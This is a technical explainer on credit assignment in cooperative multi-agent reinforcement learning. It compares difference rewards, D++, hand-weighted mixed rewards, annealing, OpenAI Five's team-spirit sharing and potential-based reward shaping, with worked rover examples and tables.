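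The subtraction removes whatever the teammates would have achieved anyway. In the example with 100 independent contributions, the other 99 appear in both terms and cancel, so $D_i$ is agent $i$'s own contribution (measured against doing nothing), and the learnability of the reward rises from 0.1 to infinity. In real tasks contributions overlap, so the cancellation is only partial. In Agogino and Tumer's original rover score, only the closest rover to a point counts. A rover is therefore rewarded only at points where it is the closest, by the difference between the value of its observation and that of the next best one, and it gets nothing for duplicating a teammate's work.

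Difference rewards also fix the problem in the two-rover example. If rover 2 goes to P2, the team observes 50% of the points without rover 1. Rover 1 then gets a difference reward of 100 − 50 = 50 for going to P1 and 50 − 50 = 0 for going to P2.

Tumer and Wolpert also define an "aristocrat" utility, which compares the agent's actual action with its average action instead of with doing nothing. Under mild approximations, it has the highest learnability of any difference reward, but it is harder to evaluate. With five possible actions, the designer may need $G$ for all five instead of for one replacement. Tumer and Wolpert found that the reward based on doing nothing, though less learnable, is still usually far better than the team reward.

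The proof requires that the subtracted term not depend on what agent $i$ did, a condition that is easy to break in practice. Suppose a rover parks in a narrow passage to photograph a point worth 1, and a teammate on its way to a point worth 3 has to turn back. The team scores 1. If the designer just deletes the parked rover from the record of the episode, the teammate still turns back, the score without the rover is 0, and the rover earns a difference reward of 1 for blocking the way. Had it stayed out of the passage, the team would have scored 3 and the rover would have earned 0. Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to replace everything the agent's behaviour influenced, which they call its effect set, instead of the agent alone. In a simulator, this means replaying the whole episode without the rover, which gives the parked rover a reward of 1 − 3 = −2.

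Replacing more than necessary doesn't break the guarantee either, but it cancels less noise. If the designer replaces the entire team, the subtracted term is a constant and the agent is learning from $G$ again.

Difference rewards do little about sparsity over time. If $G$ arrives only at the end of the episode, so does $D_i$, and the rover still has to learn which of its steps earned it. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines difference rewards with a form of shaping that can provide rewards at earlier steps.

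Under tight coupling, $D_i$ is often zero for every agent. Say one rover is at a point that needs three rovers. The team scores 0 with or without it, so its difference reward is 0, the same as for a rover that never moved. If a second rover joins, both still get 0. *The Power of Suggestion* (Zerbel and Tumer, 2020) gives the example of a table that takes at least three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it has found the right action, but gets no reward until two others try at the same time.

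### Adding copies instead of removing the agent

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed a reward for this situation. Difference rewards ask how much worse the team would do without the agent. D++ asks how much better it would do with extra copies of the agent:

$$D^{n}_{++}(i) = \frac{G(z \cup n \text{ copies of } i) - G(z)}{n}$$

If one rover is at a point that needs three, adding one copy of it changes nothing. Adding two copies completes the group, and if the point is worth 1, the rover's reward is (1 − 0)/2 = 1/2. The copies exist only in the reward calculation. A rover in an empty part of the map gets no reward, because its copies would be in the same place.

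Dividing by $n$ makes the reward smaller when more partners are missing. A lone rover would get 1/2 at a point that needs three rovers and 1/6 at a point of equal value that needs seven. Setting $n = -1$ gives the ordinary difference reward $D_i$, because adding −1 copies means removing the agent, and dividing by −1 flips the sign.

D++ fails once the group is complete, since a fourth rover at the point adds nothing and every copy is worth 0. Rahmattalabi and colleagues therefore compute both rewards and use the higher one. Zerbel and Tumer spell out the procedure for a team of $N$ agents:

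1. Compute the difference reward $D_i$.
2. Compute D++ with $N - 1$ copies. If the result is no higher than $D_i$, give the agent $D_i$ and stop.
3. Otherwise try one copy, then two, and so on. Give the agent the first D++ value that is higher than the one before it.

To implement this, the designer has to set the value for zero copies to 0, because the formula would divide by zero. For a point that is worth 1 and needs three rovers, each rover at the point then gets the following:

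| Rovers at the point | $G$ | $D_i$ | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The combined reward now rises as soon as the first rover arrives, long before the team succeeds. The last row shows an oddity of difference rewards. With four rovers at the point, any one could leave without harm, so all four get 0 even though the team has succeeded. If two respond by leaving at the same time, the team loses the point.

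Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ on simulated exploration robots. In two experiments, 12 identical robots had 10 points to observe, and each point required 3 robots in one experiment and 6 in the other. The other two experiments used 9 robots of mixed types and 15 points. Each point required either one robot of each of three types, or three of one type and one of each of the other two. The team score also depended on how close the observing robots were.

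They trained the robots with cooperative coevolution, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a separate population of $k$ neural networks for each robot. In every generation, mutation doubles each population to $2k$. The algorithm then forms teams by drawing one network at random from each population, runs the teams, and gives every network its own fitness. The best $k$ in each population survive. This set-up makes rewards easy to compare because only the fitness has to change. They ran it with $G$, difference rewards and D++.

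D++ did better than both $G$ and difference rewards, whose learners had more trouble as the coupling got tighter or the robots more varied. The arithmetic above would lead us to expect this. The hard versions remained difficult with D++. In the mixed-team experiments, the scale for the team score runs to 50 when a point needs one robot of each type and only to 14 when it needs five robots. Exact copies can't supply a missing type of robot, so the extra partners in those runs presumably included other types. Zerbel and Tumer describe a later variant in which agents learn which types of partner to add.

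The comparison also did not include a simple distance reward for robots that approach points, so it shows that D++ is better than $G$ and $D_i$ in these tasks, but not that it is better than a distance reward.

### What D++ gives up

D++ gets its denser feedback by dropping the alignment guarantee. For example, suppose there are four rovers and two points that each need three rovers, with point A worth 1 and point B worth 2. Three rovers are at A and one is at B, so the team scores 1. If a rover moves from A to B, neither point has enough rovers and the team score falls to 0. But the rover's own reward rises from 1 to 2, because one copy of it would complete the group at B. This is a disagreement under the alignment test described earlier, so it makes sense to run that test on D++ as well as on hand-written rewards.

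Agents can also get stuck pursuing groups that will never form. Zerbel and Tumer use a task in which agents have to watch every side of a polygon, so a hexagon needs six agents and a triangle three. An agent alone at the hexagon gets a positive D++ reward, although five more agents are much less likely to turn up there than two at the triangle. To fix this, they have an outside supervisor, such as a human, choose which imaginary partners to add. At the hexagon it suggests partners that do nothing, which makes the reward zero, and at the triangle it suggests useful ones. They report that teams converged on the desired behaviour more reliably with these suggestions. However, somebody has to know which joint actions are worth learning, and a reward derived from $G$ was supposed to make that kind of task knowledge unnecessary.

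### The cost of imaginary situations

Both difference rewards and D++ require the value of $G$ in situations that did not occur. Each evaluation takes little compute if $G$ is a formula over the rovers' positions and the designer can ignore effects on teammates, but the procedure can need many of them. For a robot alone at a point that needs six, D++ evaluates $G$ once without the robot, once with the maximum number of copies, and five more times as the number of copies goes from one to five. With 12 robots, a single episode can need around 80 evaluations of $G$ instead of one. The number of calls to $G$ is therefore the right unit for comparing these rewards, and Rahmattalabi and colleagues plot their mixed-team results against it rather than against the number of episodes.

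If the only way to get $G$ is to run the real system, the designer can't compute the imaginary scores at all. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) calls difference rewards potentially impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state, and Foerster and colleagues object that they need a simulator or an estimate of the reward function. Foerster and colleagues' own method, COMA, uses a central critic instead. It compares the critic's estimate for the action that agent $i$ took with the average estimate over all the actions it could have taken:

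$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big)$$

The teammates' actions $a_{-i}$ stay fixed, as in a difference reward, but nobody has to replay the episode. However, the agents have to learn $Q$, and early in training it can be badly wrong. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) presents Dr.Reinforce, an algorithm that avoids this problem by applying the subtraction directly to the reward function and using the result in a policy gradient. This works when the designer knows the reward function.

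In some tasks it's easy to actually run the imaginary situation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains pairs of language models in which a "Thinker" helps a "Solver" answer a question. To measure the Thinker's contribution, the method has the Solver answer the question again without the Thinker's output, and subtracts the reward for that answer from the reward for the joint one. If the Solver is right both times, the Thinker gets no credit. Each comparison requires generating an extra answer.

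Estimating $G$ from data is least likely to work when the team has never scored, which is also when D++ would help most. A model fitted only to scores of zero will predict zero for a rover with two imaginary partners as well. The designer therefore has to be able to calculate $G$ for a success the team has never had.

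## Adding the two rewards with hand-set weights

A designer who can't calculate $G$ for imaginary situations can keep a simple distance reward and add the team reward to it. At each step, agent $i$ then learns from the mixed reward

$$m_i^t = r_i^t + w\,G^t$$

where $G^t$ is the team reward at the last step and zero before that, and $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses. With no discounting, the agent's return for the episode is $R_i + wG$.

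Designers usually find the weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports researchers' own accounts of how they chose the rewards in eight publications on self-driving. In all eight cases, they wrote a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the learner produced a policy they were happy with. Informal conversations with researchers, also reported in the paper, suggest that the practice is common in many other fields.

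### The usual procedure

For a team with one dense and one sparse reward, the procedure looks like this:

1. Normalise both rewards so that they have a similar size. Otherwise $w$ also has to convert between units, such as metres of distance and percentages of points observed.
2. Choose a grid of weights, usually spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.
3. Train a team from scratch with each weight, using several random seeds.
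4. Test the trained teams on $G$ alone and keep the weight with the best average. The mixed returns are no use for this comparison, because a higher $w$ gives the same behaviour a different score.
5. If necessary, fade out the dense reward during training, which adds at least one more setting to the search.

Khadka and colleagues followed the first four steps for the methods they compared with MERL on the rover task. After a grid search, they gave the team reward a weight of 10 to make up for its sparsity, but every weight they tried failed with MATD3, one of those methods.

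Normalising is awkward when the team reward is very sparse. A common approach is to divide each reward by its standard deviation over recent episodes. But if every team score so far is zero, the standard deviation is also zero, and the first success changes the scale abruptly. It's safer to divide $G$ by a fixed number, such as the highest possible score.

The search also multiplies the number of training runs. Four weights with five seeds each take 20 runs, and trying three fading speeds for each weight raises that to 60. If the best weight is different on another map, the designer has to repeat the search.

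### Why the right weight depends on the map

In the two-rover layout, rover 1 can drive to the nearby point (the greedy choice) or take a longer trip and leave the nearby point to its teammate (the cooperative choice). Suppose the greedy choice gives rover 1 a local return of −2 and the team a score of 0.5, while the cooperative choice gives −5 and 1. If the team score has weight $w$, the mixed return is $-2 + 0.5w$ for the greedy choice and $-5 + w$ for the cooperative one, so the cooperative choice has the higher return only if $w > 6$.

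Now suppose the second point is further away, so that the cooperative choice gives a local return of −11. With everything else unchanged, the rover cooperates only if $w > 18$. A designer who had chosen $w = 10$ using the first map, where it produces cooperation, would get a greedy rover on this one.

In general, cooperation has the higher mixed return when

$$w > \frac{R_i^{\text{greedy}} - R_i^{\text{coop}}}{G^{\text{coop}} - G^{\text{greedy}}}$$

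The numerator is the local loss, or how much of its own reward the agent gives up by cooperating. The denominator is the team gain. (The formula assumes that both are positive. If cooperating costs the agent nothing, there is no conflict to resolve.)

Distance changes the local loss, and other features of the map change the team gain. If $G$ is the fraction of points observed, each point counts for less on a map with more of them. For the weighted team gain to exceed a local loss of 3, the weight must be above 6 if the rover adds one point out of two, and above 60 if it adds one point out of 20.

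Normalising the rewards doesn't remove this problem. Dividing them by fixed numbers multiplies every threshold by the same factor, so the second map in the example still needs three times the weight of the first.

When outcomes are uncertain, the returns in the formula are averages, and a small effect on the team's chances can require a large weight on the team reward. Suppose one language model writes a plan and another uses it to answer a question. The team gets 1 for a correct answer, and the planner gets an extra 0.2 if its plan follows a template. The answer is correct 70% of the time with a template plan and 75% of the time with a freer one. Dropping the template reduces the planner's own reward by 0.2 and raises the team's by 0.05 on average, so it benefits the planner overall only if $w > 4$. With a weight of 1, the planner would learn to follow the template, even though a correct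 answer would be worth five times as much as following it.

A designer could try to choose a weight high enough for every map. If an agent's local return always lies in a range of width $b$, and $g$ is the smallest possible improvement in the team score, any $w$ above $b/g$ is high enough. For a rover that can be up to 30 units from the nearest point on each of 50 steps, $b$ is 1,500. With four points, $g$ is 0.25, so any weight above 6,000 is safe.

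### Why a very large weight does not help before the first success

A weight of 6,000 corrects the objective in the sense that no amount of local reward can make up for a lost point. But it doesn't help a team that has never scored, because $6{,}000 \times 0$ is still 0. Every episode has the same mixed return as with $w = 1$, and the agents learn only from the distance reward.

The threshold formula shows the same problem. A rover that goes alone to a point that needs three rovers does not increase the team reward, so no finite weight can justify a longer trip. The weight matters only when two rovers are already waiting there, and the distance reward gives them no reason to wait together unless the point is the closest one to both.

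A very large weight can also cause problems after the first success. The critic must then predict returns in the thousands, while the distance reward may differ by only a unit or so between a good move and a bad one. Small percentage errors in the critic's predictions can hide those differences. Scaling down the whole mixed reward doesn't help, since it shrinks the distance reward as well, which leaves the team training more or less on $G$ alone.

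The weight on the team reward has to be high enough to make cooperation worthwhile and low enough for the agents to keep learning from the dense individual reward. There may be no such weight, especially if the team has to handle many different maps.

Khadka and colleagues show how mixing the rewards can fail on the rover task with a coupling requirement of three. They trained a team on the mixed reward with MADDPG, a policy gradient method whose critic sees all the agents, and plotted the rovers' paths. The rovers had learned to detect points and drive to them, which the local reward was designed to teach, but the team didn't observe a single point and its score stayed at zero. Some rovers chased points without regard to their teammates, and others seemed to move at random. The evidence is a set of example paths, though, not a curve of the local return over training.

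Khadka and colleagues blame the fixed weight, because the reward that matters most changes as the team learns. The rovers need to learn first to drive and later to meet. This is also the reason for fading out the dense reward.

### Fading out the dense reward

Annealing means changing a setting gradually during training. To anneal the dense reward, the designer multiplies it by a factor that falls from 1 to 0:

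$$m_i^t = \lambda_k\, r_i^t + w\,G^t, \qquad \lambda_k = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{K}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of training steps so far and $K$ is the step at which the dense reward disappears. Shrinking the dense reward has the same effect on the agent's preferences as raising the weight on the team reward, so the effective weight is $w/\lambda_k$. With $w = 10$, the agent prefers cooperation from the start on a map with a threshold of 6. On a map with a threshold of 18, it does so once $\lambda_k$ drops below 10/18, about 44% of the way through the fade. By the end, the effective weight is above any finite threshold, so the designer no longer needs a different $w$ for each map.

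However, the fade only changes which behaviour is best, and the learner still has to find it. A rover that has practised its trip to the nearby point for 44% of the fade may rarely try the longer one. And if the team has never scored by step $K$, both parts of the reward are zero and the agents have nothing to learn from. One precaution is to start the fade only when the team earns $G$ in a reasonable share of its episodes.

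If a replay buffer stores the mixed reward, each old record contains the value of $\lambda_k$ from when the team collected it, so the critic learns from several different objectives at once. Storing $r_i$ and $G$ separately and combining them when the learner draws the record avoids this. The right speed for the fade is harder to settle. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods, including scheduled ones like this, and describes the relationship between adaptation speed and learner stability as unresolved.

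Fading is common in Overcooked, where the cooks get a reward of 20 for each soup they deliver. They first have to put the ingredients in a pot, pick up a plate, collect the cooked soup and carry it to the counter. Designers add dense rewards for these intermediate steps and phase them out, so that the cooks finish training on the deliveries that will count in the test. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rewards help by training two existing methods, MEP and HSP, with the dense rewards and with the delivery reward alone. Each method trains a cook alongside a varied population of partners. MEP creates the variety by encouraging diverse behaviour in the population, and HSP by giving partners hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes.

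The table shows the average return with unfamiliar partners, plus or minus the standard deviation over three training seeds.

| Layout | MEP, sparse only | MEP, dense rewards | HSP, sparse only | HSP, dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 133.5 ± 3.8 | 127.4 ± 5.7 | 130.9 ± 5.2 | 134.0 ± 2.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 4.6 ± 1.4 | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 10.2 ± 10.1 | 41.1 ± 10.0 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 5.6 ± 10.6 | 16.6 ± 1.2 | −1.9 ± 1.7 | 29.4 ± 3.8 |
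| Bothway Coordination | 13.1 ± 3.7 | 22.8 ± 5.6 | 41.8 ± 37.0 | 55.0 ± 3.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 8.3 ± 4.6 | 21.4 ± 1.7 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can work independently, the dense rewards made no clear difference. In Coordination Ring, where they share a narrow space, the dense rewards raised MEP's score almost ninefold and HSP's fourfold. In Counter Circuit, they helped HSP but not MEP. HSP's sparse-only score in Bothway Coordination varied widely between seeds, which suggests that the agents learned to earn the delivery reward in some runs but not in others. Dense rewards would then help there mainly by making success more reliable.

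Because the partners were unfamiliar, these scores reflect how well a cook adapts to others as well as how well it learned to make soup. The experiment also doesn't compare phasing out the dense rewards with keeping them, so it's evidence for adding them but not specifically for phasing them out.

### Sharing rewards between teammates in OpenAI Five

The best-known team trained on hand-weighted rewards is OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes fight over a map, and a team wins when it destroys the main building in the enemy's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system learned by playing against copies of itself, using a policy gradient method. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero, so a reward for winning alone gives very little information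 about any single decision.

The designers therefore rewarded more than 20 kinds of events that human players generally consider good or bad. The table shows some of them.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
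| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |

The negative reward for a kill corrects for overlap between terms. A kill also brings gold and experience, which already earn the heroes rewards, and the −0.6 reduces the total. In a sum with this many terms, the designer can't set each weight in isolation.

Another oddity is that a barracks has a higher reward than winning the game. The listed values are only starting points, though, because every reward except the one for winning shrinks as the game goes on:

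$$\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i \times 0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is a hero's reward and $T$ is the time since the start of the game. A barracks is worth about 1.3 after 30 minutes and 0.8 after 40, while winning is still worth 5. The designers introduced this factor because heroes become much stronger later in the game and collect rewards faster, which would otherwise make the learner neglect the opening. It also means that winning carries more relative weight towards the end.

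Next, the designers had to decide how far heroes should share their rewards. They used a parameter called team spirit, written $\tau$:

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is the average reward of the five heroes. If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, then at $\tau = 0$ that hero keeps it all. At $\tau = 0.5$ it gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1, and at $\tau = 1$ all five get 0.2. The total is always 1, so team spirit only changes how the reward is divided.

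Full reward sharing removes a hero's incentive to steal kills from teammates. If a hero takes a kill that a teammate was about to make, it gains reward at $\tau = 0$ but gains nothing from the swap at $\tau = 1$. According to the press report *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team with inhuman precision*, the bots stole kills from one another when each was told to do as well as it could on its own, and began to work together as team spirit increased.

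Berner and colleagues wanted to end at $\tau = 1$ because their goal was for the whole team to succeed. But full sharing makes credit assignment harder, so they started with a low $\tau$ and raised it during training. An early published version of the reward began at 0.2, and the long training run reached 1. OpenAI also annealed the discount factor, which changes how much a distant win counts compared with an immediate reward.

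A small experiment supports starting with a low $\tau$. It measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on game results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that later beat the world champions scores 254. Heroes with $\tau = 0$ learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, while those with $\tau = 0.5$ were fastest at ratings of 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected $\tau = 1$ to be best later in training, but the experiment stopped too early to show that.

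Even at $\tau = 1$, the heroes maximise the team's average shaped reward rather than its chance of winning. At one stage, all five heroes habitually stayed together on one of the map's three main paths and fought anyone who came near. This earned them more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because they gave up the resources on the other paths. Sharing rewards can't fix this kind of problem, since all five heroes benefit at first. The designers responded by assigning heroes to paths at random and adding a penalty of 0.15 per second for being on the wrong one. A later experiment showed that these changes had provided little benefit, so the penalty may have been unnecessary.

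Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller system on wins and losses alone. To their surprise, it reached a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written bot, although it learned much more slowly than the same system with shaped rewards. This result may not hold for a tightly coupled rover team, because in self-play one side wins every finished game, so training includes both wins and losses from the start.

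### Weights that only suit one learner or one map

A less visible risk of tuning by trial and error is that the weights may work well with the learner and maps used for tuning but badly with others. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) identifies this overfitting as one of two ways the process leads to bad rewards, the other being an invalid specification of the task.

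A learner's discount factor alone can cause it. In the earlier example on a line, rover 1 gives up 9 units of its own return over six steps to raise the team score from 0.5 to 1. The local loss is spread over the first five steps, but the team reward arrives only at the sixth, so discounting reduces the team gain more than the local loss. The table shows how far the threshold moves.

| Discount factor | Local loss | Team gain | $w$ must exceed |
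|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.97 | 8.5 | 0.43 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.016 | 244 |

A designer who tuned the weight with a discount factor of 0.97 might settle on 25. Another designer who used the same weight in a learner with a discount factor of 0.5 would get a greedy rover and might conclude that the new learner was worse. The choice of algorithm also matters. In the foraging experiments by Wu and colleagues, the same fixed shaping reward helped MAPPO on the two larger maps but gave QMIX no clear benefit on them.

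Someone who reuses a reward from a published paper often can't tell which settings its weights were meant for. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* looked closely at ten papers and found that only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address overfitting to maps in *Inverse Reward Design*. They point out that designers make sure a reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind, but optimising the same reward in a new scenario, such as unfamiliar terrain, can have bad results. They therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the training scenarios. The agent infers which objectives would fit that evidence and plans cautiously where those objectives differ. For a rover team, a weight of 10 chosen on a map with a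 threshold of 6 would then be evidence that the designer wanted cooperation on that map, not that one extra point is worth exactly 5 units of distance everywhere.

Even the order of changes during training can matter. When Berner and colleagues trained a second system from scratch, an item called Divine Rapier made the heroes play worse. A hero that dies drops the item, and an enemy can pick it up. The first system had learned to play with it without trouble, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because they added the item to that run only after team spirit had reached 1. The second run had the item from the start, when a valuable object changing hands may have made individual rewards too erratic for the critic to predict. They didn't test this explanation, but banning the item allowed the second system to keep improving.

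A designer can check for overfitting by holding some maps out of the weight search and testing the final weights on them, and by repeating a few runs with another learner or discount factor. When no formula for $G$ exists, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric that compares a reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's preferences. The paper warns that the metric may mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes.

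### The case for tuning by hand

Tuning the weights by hand takes little design effort and works with any learner that accepts a single reward. It doesn't require simulating hypothetical situations or running a second optimiser. On a small task with one map, 20 short runs may cost less than a day of an engineer's time.

Hand-set weights have also produced very strong systems. Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function for OpenAI Five once, at the start of the project, from what team members knew about the game. They made only minor changes when new versions of the game came out, and found that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games, although the count includes games that human players abandoned. In *jsevillamol's shortform*, a set of forum comments, jsevillamol cites the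 system as evidence that small errors in a reward don't always grow into large failures, because it performed well with "a seriously buggy reward function", but calls the example "hardly conclusive".

That caution seems right, because OpenAI Five also had ten months of training on an enormous amount of computing power, and a smaller version of it learned a fair amount from wins and losses alone. It was also impractical for its designers to repeat full-scale training with different weights, so nobody knows how much better or worse other weights would have done.

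The designers did measure the real objective throughout. A separate group of computers kept downloading the latest version of the system and playing it against 83 reference players of known skill, which gave a new rating about every two hours. If the rating fell while they were phasing in a new feature, they went back and introduced it more slowly.

The shaped reward couldn't have replaced these ratings. While investigating a failed update, one of the researchers found that after setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, the system won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. The shaped reward hardly changed, which Berner and colleagues believe is why the optimiser had never found the improvement. In Khadka and colleagues' rover team, by contrast, the local skill improved but the team score didn't. It therefore helps to record $R_i$ and $G$ as separate curves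 when training on a mixed reward, since their weighted sum can hide both kinds of change.

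## Shaping rewards without changing which policies are best

With a mixed reward, the designer needs a weight that makes cooperation worthwhile on every map. Another option is to restrict the form of the extra reward so that it can't change which policies are best, whatever its size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described such a form for a single agent. The designer writes a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number, higher for more promising states. On each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its original reward plus

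$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor. If the potential is the negative of a rover's distance to a point, and there is no discounting, the rover earns 1 for each unit it moves closer and loses 1 for each unit it moves away.

### Why the extra reward cancels out

The proof adds up the extra reward over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\Phi(s_t) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

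The potential of each state between the first and the last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. The starting term $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy, but the final term depends on where the agent ends up.

In a task that never ends, the final term goes to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In episodes that end, the usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Shaping then adds the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every policy's return, so it can't change their ranking. Bahrpeyma notes that this condition comes from later work, which showed that breaking it changes what the agent learns.

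The table shows the effect in the two-rover example, where Rover 1 starts 4 units from P2 and 6 from P1, and the episode lasts six steps. The potential is the negative distance to the closest point, with no discounting and a final potential of zero.

| Rover 1's plan | Extra reward at each step | Total | $G$ if rover 2 goes to P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Go to P1 | −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 100% |
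| Go to P2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 50% |

All three plans earn 4, so any positive weight on $G$ makes P1 the best choice. With the plain distance reward, the weight had to be above 18. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, staying put earns 0 and the other two plans still earn 4, which rewards the rover for ending at a point whether or not that helps the team.

### A short loop

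A plain bonus for approaching a point doesn't cancel when the agent moves away again. Suppose a rover gets 1 for every step that brings it closer and nothing for moving away. If its distance to the point goes 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, it earns 2 and is back where it started. In 50 steps it can do this 12 times and earn 24, while driving straight to the point earns only 3. Bahrpeyma describes a case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

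With the potential-based reward and no discounting, the same loop earns 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the four steps earn 1.06, 1.03, −0.94 and −0.91, for a discounted total of about 0.34. A rover that stays parked at distance 3 earns 0.09 per step, which gives the same discounted total over four steps, so the loop has no advantage over waiting.

The discount factor in $F$ has to match the learner's. If the designer leaves it out of $F$ but the learner discounts at 0.97, circling the loop earns a discounted total of about 0.12 and parking earns 0, so circling is again better than parking.

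Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of additive reward leaves the best policies unchanged in every task. Other forms can do so in particular tasks, but only under further assumptions about how the task works.

### How a reward that cancels can still help

If every policy gets the same extra total, the benefit must come from its timing. A learner that updates after each step gets feedback on a good move immediately, long before it has learned that the extra rewards will even out. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose value estimates start at the potential. The potential therefore works as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience later corrects.

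Bahrpeyma says this equivalence holds for learners that keep a table of values and choose actions by comparing them, but warns designers not to assume it for neural networks. In theory, adding a constant to the potential doesn't change which actions are best, but the survey cites experiments with deep networks in which doing so measurably changed how well the shaping worked.

The cancellation has two consequences for teams with a sparse reward. An evolutionary algorithm that scores whole episodes gets no help from this kind of shaping, because (without discounting, and from a fixed start) every policy's fitness changes by the same amount. A gradient learner does get help, but only for a while. If the team never scores, an accurate critic eventually predicts $V(s) = -\Phi(s)$, and the basic ingredient of the advantage becomes

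$$\delta = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = 0$$

for every action. The shaping therefore has to lead the team to a first success before the critic has fully learned to predict it. A plain distance reward would keep pulling the rovers towards points indefinitely, but it might also pull them to the wrong ones.

### Nash equilibria with several agents

"The best policy" is harder to define for an agent in a team, because it depends on what the teammates do. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can improve its own average return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

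$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'$$

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can increase its expected return by changing only its own policy. If the teammates' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem, and shaping subtracts $\Phi_i(s_0)$ from its return under every policy, so the ranking of its policies stays the same. This holds for any number of shaped agents, each with its own potential. The potential can also depend on an agent's own observations instead of the full state, because the intermediate terms cancel whatever their values.

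However, a game can have several equilibria, and some may be much worse than others. Suppose two rovers each choose between a far point worth 10 and a near point worth 6, and the team is rewarded only if both choose the same point. The table shows the team reward.

| | Rover 2 goes far | Rover 2 goes near |
|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 goes far | 10 | 0 |
| Rover 1 goes near | 0 | 6 |

Both rovers going far is an equilibrium. Both going near is also an equilibrium, because a rover that switches alone reduces the reward from 6 to 0. If untrained rovers reach the far point only 20% of the time and otherwise end up at the near one, a rover earns an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 by going far and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 by going near. Both rovers would therefore learn to go near, which would lower the average reward for going far even further.

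Shaping can influence which equilibrium the rovers reach. If reaching a point takes several steps, a potential that rises towards the far point makes the rovers try that point more often early on. A potential based on the closest point could make them try it less often. If the whole game were a single step, shaping would add the same constant to every cell and change nothing. The guarantee also covers equilibria in which the team fails completely. When a point needs three rovers, it is an equilibrium for all of them to stay away, because no single rover can earn anything by going there alone.

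Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game with two agents. The first agent either takes a safe reward of 9 or enters a state where both agents choose an action. They get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Matching and playing safe are equilibria, but mismatching isn't, since the first agent could do better by playing safe. Each type of agent trained 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each time.

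| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | The best outcome in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe choice, never the best outcome |
| Bonus for mismatching that is not potential-based | Mismatching |

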